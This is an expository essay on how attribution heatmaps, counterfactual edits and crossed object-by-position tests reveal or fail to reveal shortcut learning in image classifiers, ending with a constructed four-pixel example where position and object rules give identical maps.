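# Object or position: what explanation methods reveal about the shortcuts of image models

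## Image classifiers, shortcuts and the methods that explain predictions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse" or "zebra", to a picture. Most image classifiers are neural networks. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a network's internal numbers, often millions of them, by adjusting them until the network's labels match those that people gave to a large set of example pictures. It is hard to tell from these numbers how the network chooses a label, so researchers have built explanation methods. Many of these produce a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to the label.

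Suppose that every horse photograph in the example set has a copyright watermark in its lower left corner, and that no zebra photograph has one. An auditor, someone who checks the network before anyone relies on it, draws the heatmap for a horse photograph, and it highlights the lower left corner instead of the horse. The auditor can see that something is wrong, but not whether the network responds to the watermark anywhere in the image or to whatever is in that corner. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) uses a watermark on horse photographs as its running example, and classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs, did learn to rely on one.

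### Scores, training sets and shortcuts

An image classifier takes an image $x$, represented as a list of pixel values, and calculates a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A final step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, so a class's probability can rise just because the other scores fell. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images typical of a class. Their heatmaps also explain the raw score.

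The labelled examples make up the training set. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which took about 12 days on a single graphics card. After each batch of 128 photographs, the algorithm adjusted the network's parameters slightly to reduce its errors. In a convolutional network like theirs, small filters slide across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Later layers apply further filters to the feature maps of earlier ones.

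Training rewards any rule that gets the labels right. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental regularity in that data no longer holds. (Some authors use the word for the cue itself, such as a watermark, rather than the rule.) *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes several cases. One network recognised cows well on grass but failed when they appeared elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

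The usual way of testing a classifier does not catch this. Engineers test it on images that it never saw in training, but they normally get those images by splitting one collection at random, so the training and test images come from the same source. In statistical terms, they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Any regularity in the collection therefore appears in both sets. In the horse example, a classifier could label by the animal, by the watermark, or by whether anything bright sits in the lower left corner. All three rules give the same answer on every test photograph, so they have the same accuracy, and enlarging the test set does not help tell them apart.

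A few exceptions in the data help less than one might hope. For any two rules $f$ and $g$, the difference between their accuracies is at most the share of images on which they disagree:

$$|\mathrm{acc}(f) - \mathrm{acc}(g)| \le P\big(f(x) \ne g(x)\big).$$

If one photograph in 200 shows a horse without the watermark or the watermark without a horse, classifying by the animal and classifying by the watermark differ in accuracy by at most half a percentage point. An engineer could easily attribute that difference to ordinary error.

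Test data from a different source, called out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data, does separate the rules, because the regularity no longer holds in it. In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a network that had learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture did no better than chance when the positions changed. In such toy pictures, only shape identifies the object, so "shape" means which object is in the image. Whether networks recognise objects by outline or by surface texture (standard networks classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant) is a separate question.

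Good o.o.d. data is hard to find, though. Hinns and Martens point out that many regularities are natural, such as boats appearing on water, so an engineer who wants images of boats without water has to search for them. Collecting more of the same data does not help either, because even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues note. Explanation methods are appealing partly because an auditor can run them on images they already have.

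### Attribution methods

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define attribution methods in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Given an image with pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a class $c$, an attribution method assigns each pixel $i$ a number $R_i$, its contribution to the class score $S_c(x)$. These numbers form an attribution map when arranged in the shape of the image. The map is usually drawn as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raised the score and blue for pixels that lowered it.

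The gradient, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score for class $c$ changes with pixel $i$. Simonyan and colleagues took its absolute value, kept the largest value across the colour channels, and obtained a map from one backward pass through the network. Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, so the sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

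Both have a blind spot where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient map gives the input no credit, although the input is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the real image:

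$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient of one half, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives the input a credit of 1. As in this example, the attributions always add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline, a property the paper calls completeness.

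Other methods alter the image and measure how the score changes. In one such method, occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball nearby stayed visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". The attribution of a patch is the score of the original image minus the score with the patch covered. The results depend a good deal on the choice of patch. Ancona and colleagues found that the map for one image concentrated on the main subject only when they used larger patches.

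Covering one region at a time gives odd totals when regions work together. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by averaging over every combination of visible regions. Let $F$ be the set of regions and $v(T)$ the score when only the regions in $T$ are visible. The value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|F| - |T| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

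Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that this is the only way to divide a score that meets three conditions, one of which is that the parts add up to the whole. Practical versions use a sample of the possible combinations of regions, because 20 regions already make about a million. For images, the regions are often superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The method also needs a concrete way to make a patch "not visible", such as replacing it with the average of its surroundings.

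A small example shows how much the definitions can differ. Take a score that equals the smaller of two pixel values, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an image of $(1, 3)$, so that the score to explain is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first pixel, while the Shapley method gives each pixel one half. Occlusion gives each pixel 1, because blanking either one takes the score to zero, so the credits add up to twice the score. All three results are correct, because the methods measure slightly different properties of the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the first two results "somewhat subjective".

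Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output instead. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way of breaking a classifier's decision down into contributions of single pixels. The method takes the class score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ passes its relevance $r_j$ to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Leaving aside bias terms and a small constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

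$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{\sum_{i'} z_{ji'}}\, r_j,$$

where $z_{ji}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. The relevances in every layer should add up to the class score, a conservation principle that *What is relevant in a text document?* applies to classifiers of text. LRP looks unlike the gradient methods, but Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of it gives exactly the same result as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero.

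Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops before it reaches the pixels. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score over that map, and adds them up:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map, and the maximum with zero keeps only the evidence for the class. The resulting map is coarse. For VGG, a widely used network at the time, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the photograph. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

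These methods all output an array of numbers, each attached to a place in one image. A place may be a single pixel, a superpixel or a cell of a coarse grid.

### Segmentation and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of an image that the model classifies differently from the original. For example, if replacing the watermark with plausible grass changes the label from "horse" to "zebra", the edited photograph is a counterfactual explanation of the label "horse". The image of the Pomeranian with its face covered, whose label changed to "tennis ball", is also a counterfactual explanation.

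To edit a watermark, one first has to find its outline. Segmentation divides an image into regions, or segments, and many segmentation models also give each segment a name from a fixed list, such as "grass" or "zebra". Hinns and Martens mention that models trained on the COCO dataset have a list of 133 names. "Watermark" is not among them, so an auditor who suspects a watermark needs a segmenter built for the purpose. This segmenter can be simple. For handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, they took the most common pixel value in each image and labelled every pixel of that colour as background.

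Their procedure for counterfactuals has four steps. A segmenter divides the image into named regions, an edit function changes one region, the classifier labels the edited image, and a search keeps the edits that changed the label. The classifier can be a black box, since the procedure uses only the labels it outputs. The edit function needs more thought, because blurring hardly alters snow or still water but alters fur a great deal, and a blurred watermark may still be recognisable. A generative model can paint over a region with something that fits its surroundings or turn it into something else, and shifting the colour tests another property.

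Hinns and Martens argue that such explanations are always correct, because the edited image by definition gets a different label. The label did change, but the reason for the change can still be in doubt. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that when a test scrambles pixels, the score may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like the altered image. A clumsy edit to a segment could change the label for the same reason.

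A counterfactual search discards edits that don't change the predicted label. It gives the auditor the altered image, its new label and, in this procedure, the name of the segment that changed. Occlusion also edits images, but its attribution map records only how far the score fell at each position.

### Attribution in current audits

Attribution remains a normal first step in checking a model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that attribution methods help with triage, debugging and initial auditing but are not enough on their own to explain a model's internal computation.

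Much of this work still consists of people looking at heatmaps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) criticise most analyses for being qualitative, going image by image, and assuming that a human could see the cue. That assumption often fails for chest X-rays and brain scans. Networks can predict a patient's sex from brain scans, for example, even though clinicians generally cannot identify the relevant features. Their alternative method divides every attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and combines the ranks over the whole test set. It then compares the audited model's ranking with those of two other models, one trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as the patient's sex, and one trained on data in which that attribute is balanced. If the audited model's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's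 even after allowing for the balanced model, they take this as evidence of a shortcut.

A ranking for the whole dataset can hide a pattern that occurs in only some of the images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore make the comparison separately for each image and group images whose maps look alike. They also note that an auditor often wants to know which cues the model uses, which groups of images those cues affect, where in the image they appear, and how they relate to the evidence the task is supposed to rest on.

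## Object rules, position rules and the test that separates them

Pictures that contain only one object help show whether a network goes by the object or by its position. Geirhos and colleagues drew a single white star or moon on a black canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Their 4,000 training images had 2,000 stars, placed at random in the top right or bottom left quarter, and 2,000 moons, placed at random in the top left or bottom right. A network could sort the training images perfectly by either shape or quarter. In the 2,000 test images, half of them stars, the shape could be anywhere on the canvas.

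They trained two networks for five passes over the data. One was fully connected, with three layers of 1,024 units. It labelled 100% of the training images correctly but only 51.0% of the test images. The other had three convolutional layers of 128 filters each, followed by global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. It scored 100% on both sets.

The difference makes sense because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, while a fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel. What a fully connected network learns about stars in the top right quarter therefore does not carry over to the top left.

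A third rule, counting white pixels, also fits the training data, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Moving a shape doesn't change its pixel count, so the convolutional network's perfect score shows that it didn't decide by the shape's quarter of the image, but doesn't prove that it recognised shapes. The network could easily count, since the average of a feature map that responds to white grows with the number of white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues note that a test with random sizes would expose a counting rule, but their test images varied only the position.

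### Three kinds of rule

Let $s$ be the object in an image and $t$ its position. For two classes $A$ and $B$, let $f(s,t)$ be the network's score for $A$ minus its score for $B$, so the network chooses $A$ when $f$ is positive. An object rule has the form $f(s,t) = g(s)$, so moving the object does not change $f$, while a position rule has the form $f(s,t) = h(t)$, so replacing the object does not change $f$. Under a mixed rule, both the object and its position affect $f$.

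Suppose that $A$ is always on the left in training and $B$ always on the right. A network that fits the data must have $f(A,\text{left}) > 0$ and $f(B,\text{right}) < 0$. The data say nothing about $A$ on the right or $B$ on the left, so there are four ways to label those two cases:

- $A$ on the right gets the label $A$ and $B$ on the left gets $B$ (label by object).
- $A$ on the right gets $B$ and $B$ on the left gets $A$ (label by position).
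- Both get $B$, so the label $A$ requires object $A$ on the left.
- Both get $A$, so the label $B$ requires object $B$ on the right.

All four make no mistakes on the training set or on test images from the same source. The number of labellings that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of objects. When $L$ objects are paired one to one with $L$ positions, the training data give labels for $L$ of the $L^2$ combinations, so $L^{L^2 - L}$ labellings fit. With three objects and three positions, there are 729.

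*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) proves that when cues are perfectly paired in the training data, the labels do not determine which cue a network uses. The paper calls such data "diagonal", because the images fill only the diagonal of a table with one cue along each side. Some settings of a network's parameters solve the whole table by the first cue, and others solve it by the second. No setting does both, but all of them solve the diagonal data, so the choice must depend on something other than the labels, such as the architecture or the training algorithm. When Scimeca and colleagues trained three very different architectures on coloured shapes, all of them strongly preferred colour. Their ranking of cues does not include position, so it cannot be used to predict whether a network will prefer position to shape.

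### The crossed test

The way out is to fill in the rest of the table. A crossed test scores every combination of object and position, including those that never occur in training. With two objects and two positions there are four scores, from which the auditor calculates two main effects and an interaction:

$$E_{\text{object}} = \tfrac12\big[f(A,\text{left}) + f(A,\text{right})\big] - \tfrac12\big[f(B,\text{left}) + f(B,\text{right})\big]$$

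$$E_{\text{position}} = \tfrac12\big[f(A,\text{left}) + f(B,\text{left})\big] - \tfrac12\big[f(A,\text{right}) + f(B,\text{right})\big]$$

$$I = \tfrac12\big[f(A,\text{left}) - f(A,\text{right})\big] - \tfrac12\big[f(B,\text{left}) - f(B,\text{right})\big]$$

The object effect is the average change in score when $A$ replaces $B$, and the position effect is the average change when the object moves from right to left. The interaction is half the difference between what that move does to $A$ and what it does to $B$. Three simple rules give these results:

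| Rule | $A$, left | $A$, right | $B$, left | $B$, right | Object effect | Position effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position rule | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Object rule | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed rule ("$A$, but only on the left") | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The auditor needs more than one edit to tell the three rules apart. Moving $A$ from the left of the image to the right lowers the score from 2 to −2 under both the position rule and the mixed rule. Replacing $A$ with $B$ on the left lowers it by the same amount under both the object rule and the mixed rule. An auditor who made only one edit would therefore mistake the mixed rule for a position rule after the first or an object rule after the second.

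An auditor who records only labels can miss an effect of position. If the scores are 5, 3, −1 and −3, in the order of the table, the labels follow the object in every case, but moving either object to the right lowers the score by 2, so the rule is mixed. The interaction is zero because the score falls by the same amount for $A$ and $B$. Converting the scores into probabilities introduces an interaction, because the move then lowers the probability of label $A$ by 4 percentage points for object $A$ and by 22 for object $B$. Raw scores are therefore safer here, as they are for heatmaps.

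Comparing accuracies is often simpler when there are many objects and positions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends labelling the same test images once by each cue and calculating the accuracy for each set of labels. Scimeca and colleagues prove that a network which follows one cue perfectly scores 100% for that cue and $1/L$ for any other, provided that the test covers the whole table evenly. If the test includes only combinations that are missing from training, a perfect position rule scores 0% for the object, because position and object always point to different labels in those images.

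*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that makes such tests easy to set up. It generates pictures of handwritten digits and controls six factors separately, including shape and position. In one of its studies, two factors are perfectly paired in training, and the test images contain only new combinations. A shape classifier that had learned position instead would score close to zero on these images, while random guessing among the three shapes would score about 33%.

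### Reading a score of 51%

An accuracy of 51.0% on 2,000 images with two equally common classes is within one standard error of 50%. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as random guessing, but a pure position rule would produce about the same accuracy. That rule labels stars correctly only in the top right and bottom left quarters, and moons correctly only in the other two. Random placement puts about half of the shapes in their usual quarters, so the rule is right about half the time. A network that answered "star" to everything would also score 50%.

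To distinguish these cases, the auditor has to split the results by both quarter and shape. A guessing network is right about half the time for each shape in each quarter. A position rule scores 100% for a shape in its usual quarters and 0% for the same shape elsewhere. Splitting by quarter alone does not separate them, because a position rule labels everything in the top right quarter a star, so it gets the stars right and the moons wrong and again averages 50%.

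In this experiment, the missing split can be estimated from another result. The fully connected network did very well on new images that kept the usual positions. If its accuracy in the usual quarters was close to 100%, those images account for about 50 of the 51 points. Its accuracy in the other quarters must then have been around 2%, far worse than guessing. Had the network recognised shapes in the usual quarters and guessed elsewhere, it would have scored about 75%. This suggests that it used a position rule, which is wrong almost every time a shape appears in the other shape's quarter.

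### Can a convolutional network use position?

In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues write that a convolutional network would be "prevented from taking this shortcut by design". Elsewhere in the paper, they make the weaker claim that convolutions make it harder for a model to use location. The results from their own convolutional network are consistent with both claims, but later experiments support only the weaker one.

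The stronger claim rests on equivariance and invariance, which are easy to confuse, as *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) points out. Equivariance means that when an object moves, the network's response to it moves by the same amount, while invariance means that the response does not change at all. Ideal convolution is equivariant, and pooling over the whole image should then make the result invariant. In practice, however, images have edges and filters often move several pixels at a time (a stride), and both disturb the equivariance.

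The edge of an image can make a max-pooled result depend on where a pixel is. If a filter copies every pixel one step to the left, a white pixel in the middle of the image survives, and the maximum over the whole output is 1. A white pixel at the left edge lands outside the image and disappears, so the maximum is 0. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a network with a single 5-by-5 filter and global max pooling, and it learned to tell perfectly whether an identical patch was in the top left or the bottom right corner.

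The edges of an image can affect units far from them, because each layer widens a unit's receptive field, the area it responds to. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in one of two corners of a black square and surrounded the square with increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18, a common network with 18 layers, could still distinguish the two positions when the border was 128 pixels wide. In a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, every point is within 112 pixels of an edge. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, failed once the border got wide.

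They also ran what amounts to a crossed test. The task was to tell a red block to the left of a green one from a green block to the left of a red one. In the training images, the first arrangement was always near the top and the second near the bottom. One test set kept these positions and the other swapped them. Over ten runs, four ways of treating the border gave these mean accuracies:

| Treatment of the border | Usual positions | Swapped positions |
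|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros added, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Opposite edge wrapped around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Enough zeros for the whole filter to pass over every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The first two networks classified images almost entirely by position, even though they were convolutional and pooled over the whole image. The last two could not use position, and changing the positions did not affect their accuracy. An engineer who tested only on the usual positions would have picked one of the first two, which had barely learned the task. Combining both test sets would not have helped much, because the first two networks would then score 50.1% and 54.1%, which looks like guessing.

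The convolutional network in the stars-and-moons experiment probably avoided the shortcut in part because it was small. With three layers of 5-by-5 filters and a stride of 2, each final unit covers only 29 by 29 pixels of a 200-by-200 canvas, so for most positions no unit covers both the shape and the edge. The red and green blocks were on a canvas only 32 pixels wide, where an edge is never far away. The network could also tell stars from moons by local features or by pixel count, which average pooling preserves. The result therefore applies to that small network and that task, and an auditor can't assume it holds for a deep network.

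Networks trained to classify ordinary photographs also learn information about position, although they are not trained to predict it. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), Islam, Jia and Bruce froze the parameters of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained one small extra layer to predict each point's horizontal position from the networks' features. The rank correlation between predicted and true position was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.012 when the extra layer received the pixels directly. This information can survive global pooling because, according to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), different channels (feature maps) encode different positions and pooling keeps the channels separate.

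Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from padding. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation from 0.742 to 0.381, and *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a network without padding cannot encode position. The red-and-green experiment contradicts this, since the network without padding relied on position more than any other. Without padding, a filter passes over edge pixels less often than over those in the middle, and a network can learn to use that difference. The VGG16 result is also hard to interpret, because the network had been trained with padding and may have worked badly without it for other reasons.

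A network that ignores position in one task may still be able to use it in another. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) reports that, of many architectures, only DenseNet-121 was invariant without having to learn invariance. The others could learn it, for example from training on ImageNet, and could lose it again in further training. Yet when Kayhan and van Gemert trained DenseNet-121 to classify images by position, it succeeded even far from the edge.

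### Position in vision transformers

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks for many tasks, receive position as an explicit input. They cut an image into square patches and exchange information between them through attention. Attention does not depend on the order of the patches, so the designer has to supply each patch's position. Absolute encodings add a learned list of numbers to each patch at the start. Rotary encodings rotate the numbers that attention compares, by angles that depend on a patch's row and column, so position affects each comparison only through the distance and direction between the two patches.

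Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. In four models with absolute encodings, they found a small set of internal features, each tied to a band of rows or columns. One of the models had 20 such features out of 3,840. When they shuffled these features between patches without changing the image, ImageNet accuracy fell by 24 to 31 percentage points. A model that recognises a dog anywhere in the image still has to represent that the head is next to the body, and the shuffling destroys that information too, so the drop does not show that the models use position rules.

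Models with rotary encodings can learn position rules, even though the encodings provide only relative positions. The models infer where a patch is from the edge of the image, much as convolutional networks do. Mannes and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a patch's row and column from the model's activations after four layers. The classifiers were right for 95–100% of patches at the border and 14–56% in the interior.

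Engineers often freeze a large model that was trained without labels and train a small classifier on its outputs, which can also contain information about position. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested several such models on microscope images that have no natural top or bottom. In the DINO series, a widely used family, the values of some output channels rose from one side of the image to the other, whatever the image showed. This effect was much weaker in models trained with supervision, such as DeiT and CLIP. If the training data pair object and position, a small classifier on top of DINO features can easily learn a position rule.

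A transformer that has positional information doesn't necessarily adopt a position rule. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which transformers kept much of their performance when researchers degraded or removed that information. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) measure the use of position directly. Their method, based on Shapley values, divides the credit for a prediction between the image and the position encoding and reports the encoding's share. They tried it on small photographs placed in one corner of a larger frame, where some classes always had the same corner and others a random one. The share was significantly higher for classes with a fixed corner. But a high share fits a position rule and a mixed rule equally well, so the method can't replace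 the crossed test.

Using position can be correct, too. Bruintjes and van Gemert also studied SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers in which the task is to name the middle digit and ignore its neighbours. The correct rule therefore depends on both the digit and its position. Transformers did much worse on SVHN without position encodings, but better without them on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in which the camera's position is arbitrary.

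### Moving an object in a photograph

A black canvas makes the crossed test easy, because a moved star leaves only black behind and covers only black. In a photograph, moving an object changes other things as well, and any of them could change the score. Suppose that an auditor wants to move the watermark on a horse photograph from the lower left corner to the upper right:

- Cutting and pasting may leave a visible outline or a blurred area, and the network may respond to that.
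- White letters that stood out against dark grass may be hard to see against a bright sky, so the network may miss the watermark for reasons unrelated to its position.
- The watermark may cover the horse's ears, and the hole it leaves in the lower left corner needs new grass, which the auditor has to invent.
- Cropping the photograph to shift the watermark also shifts everything else relative to the edges, and may cut something off.

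Vision transformers add a difficulty because they divide an image into patches. Bruintjes and van Gemert observe that shifting an image by exactly one patch width produces identical patches in new places. If the shift isn't a whole number of patch widths, the contents of the patches change as well as their positions. Moving an object by whole patch widths keeps the patches inside it the same, though those at its outline will still contain some new background.

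The basic control is to cut the object out and paste it back where it was. Let $x$ be the original image, $x_0$ the version with the object pasted back in place, and $x_1$ the version with the object moved. The total change in score then splits into two parts:

$$f(x_1) - f(x) = \big[f(x_1) - f(x_0)\big] + \big[f(x_0) - f(x)\big].$$

The second bracket is the effect of editing without moving. If the scores for $x$, $x_0$ and $x_1$ are 2.0, 1.4 and −1.0, the total drop is 3.0, of which editing alone accounts for 0.6. The control image has to go through every step that the moved image does, including filling the hole, blending the outline and saving the file, because simply pasting identical pixels back reproduces the original.

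This control does not test the effects of placing the watermark at the new location. To test these, the auditor can leave the watermark where it is and paste a piece of plain background with the same outline over the spot in the upper right. If the score drops by as much as it did when the watermark moved there, the likely cause is the covered content or the outline. To check for poor contrast, the auditor can, for example, move the watermark to several places with light and dark backgrounds. A generative model can blend the object in better than simple pasting, but it may also alter pixels elsewhere in the image.

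The other half of the crossed test, putting a different object in the lower left corner, needs the same care. A logo of about the same size and brightness is a better substitute than a large red square, which might change the score because it is conspicuous. The auditor should calculate the object effect, the position effect and the interaction within each photograph before averaging, so that differences between photographs are not mistaken for effects of the watermark or its position.

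## What a single attribution map leaves undecided

The crossed test needs edited photographs, and good edits take effort. A heatmap needs only the original photograph, so auditors often start there. In the horse example, though, heat exactly over the watermark does not prove that the network recognises watermarks:

1. An attribution map gives every pixel or region of one image a score for its contribution to one prediction.
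2. When the watermark is in its usual corner, the pixels that contribute are those of the watermark, whether the network uses an object rule or a position rule. Under an object rule they contribute because they form a watermark, and under a position rule because they are bright and in that corner.
3. Both rules therefore lead to heat on the watermark, and an auditor who sees it cannot tell which one the network uses.

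This argument is only about which pixels the maps highlight. A four-pixel example proves that the maps for the two rules can also be identical in their exact numbers. When the numbers do differ, a careful auditor might learn to tell the rules apart.

### Two rules with identical maps

The example is constructed for this purpose and does not come from a published experiment. An image is a row of four pixels, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the left and $x_3$ and $x_4$ on the right. Empty background has the value 0. Object $A$ consists of two neighbouring pixels with values $(1, 1)$, and object $B$ of two with values $(1, -1)$. The training set has two images, $A$ on the left, $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and $B$ on the right, $(0, 0, 1, -1)$. A positive score means label $A$. Consider these two rules:

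$$P = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - x_3^2 - x_4^2, \qquad O = 2(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4).$$

$P$ is a position rule. Squaring removes the signs, which are all that distinguishes $A$ from $B$, so only the side matters. $O$ is an object rule, because the product of two neighbours is positive for $A$ and negative for $B$ on either side. Their scores agree on the training images and have opposite signs on the other two:

| Image | Position rule $P$ | Object rule $O$ |
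|---|---|---|
| $A$ on the left (training) | 2 | 2 |
| $B$ on the right (training) | −2 | −2 |
| $A$ on the right | −2 | 2 |
| $B$ on the left | 2 | −2 |

On the training images, four common attribution methods give the same map for both rules. Integrated gradients and Shapley values use an image of zeros as the baseline here:

| Method | $A$ on the left, either rule | $B$ on the right, either rule |
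|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2, −2) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, −1) |
| Shapley values | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, −1) |

The difference between the rules explains most of this:

$$P - O = (x_1 - x_2)^2 - (x_3 + x_4)^2.$$

Both brackets are zero on both training images. A square has zero slope where it equals zero, so the two rules have the same score and the same gradient on these images. Integrated gradients uses the gradients along a path on which the image fades to zero. The brackets stay zero at every brightness, so the two rules' gradients agree along the whole path. Their Shapley values also agree, but for a different reason. Under $P$, each pixel of $A$ adds 1 to the score by itself. Under $O$, a single pixel of $A$ adds nothing and the pair adds 2, which the Shapley formula splits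 equally, so each pixel again gets 1. The same reasoning gives −1 for each pixel of $B$ under both rules.

For any weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the mixed rule $(1-w)P + wO$ gives the same scores and maps on the training images as $P$ and $O$, so the maps contain no information about $w$. In a crossed test, the mixed rule's object effect is $4w$ and its position effect is $4(1-w)$.

These methods, like occlusion, use only the original image, tiny changes to it, and versions with parts dimmed or blanked out. None of them runs the network on an image with the object in a different place, where the two rules would give different outputs.

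The example proves only that the maps can coincide. A real network usually responds in related ways to the same object on the left and on the right, because the same filters process both. Maps of a network that recognises watermarks might show more heat on the edges of the letters than maps of one that responds to brightness in a corner. But an auditor could use that difference only after finding out what each kind of network's maps look like. The example also doesn't cover LRP or Grad-CAM, whose maps depend on how a network computes its score as well as on the score itself.

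### Occlusion, pairs of pixels and moved objects

Occlusion does give different numbers in the four-pixel example. If $A$ is on the left and the auditor blanks one of its pixels, the score drops by 1 under $P$ and by 2 under $O$, because $O$ needs both pixels. The maps are therefore $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(2, 2, 0, 0)$. Both highlight the same pixels, and they look identical if the software scales the colours to the largest value in each map. If the auditor uses a patch that covers both pixels, the score drops by 2 under either rule, so the numbers are the same too.

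The different drops are still a useful clue. Under $O$ they add up to 4, twice the score, which means that the pixels work together. An auditor can measure this directly with the interaction of two pixels, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain. If $v(T)$ is the score when only the pixels in $T$ are visible, the interaction of pixels 1 and 2 is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

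For $A$ on the left, this equals $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ under $P$ and $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$ under $O$. (The interaction in the crossed test is a different quantity that compares objects and positions instead of pixels.) So a method that scores pairs of pixels can distinguish two rules that gradients and Shapley values cannot tell apart.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, make the same point about logical rules. They trained networks on artificial data labeled by simple combinations of AND and OR, and argue that compressing the interactions between inputs into one score per input loses important information. Scoring pairs of inputs helped distinguish the logical relations. In the four-pixel example, $O$ resembles an AND because it needs both pixels, while $P$ adds up the pixels' separate contributions.

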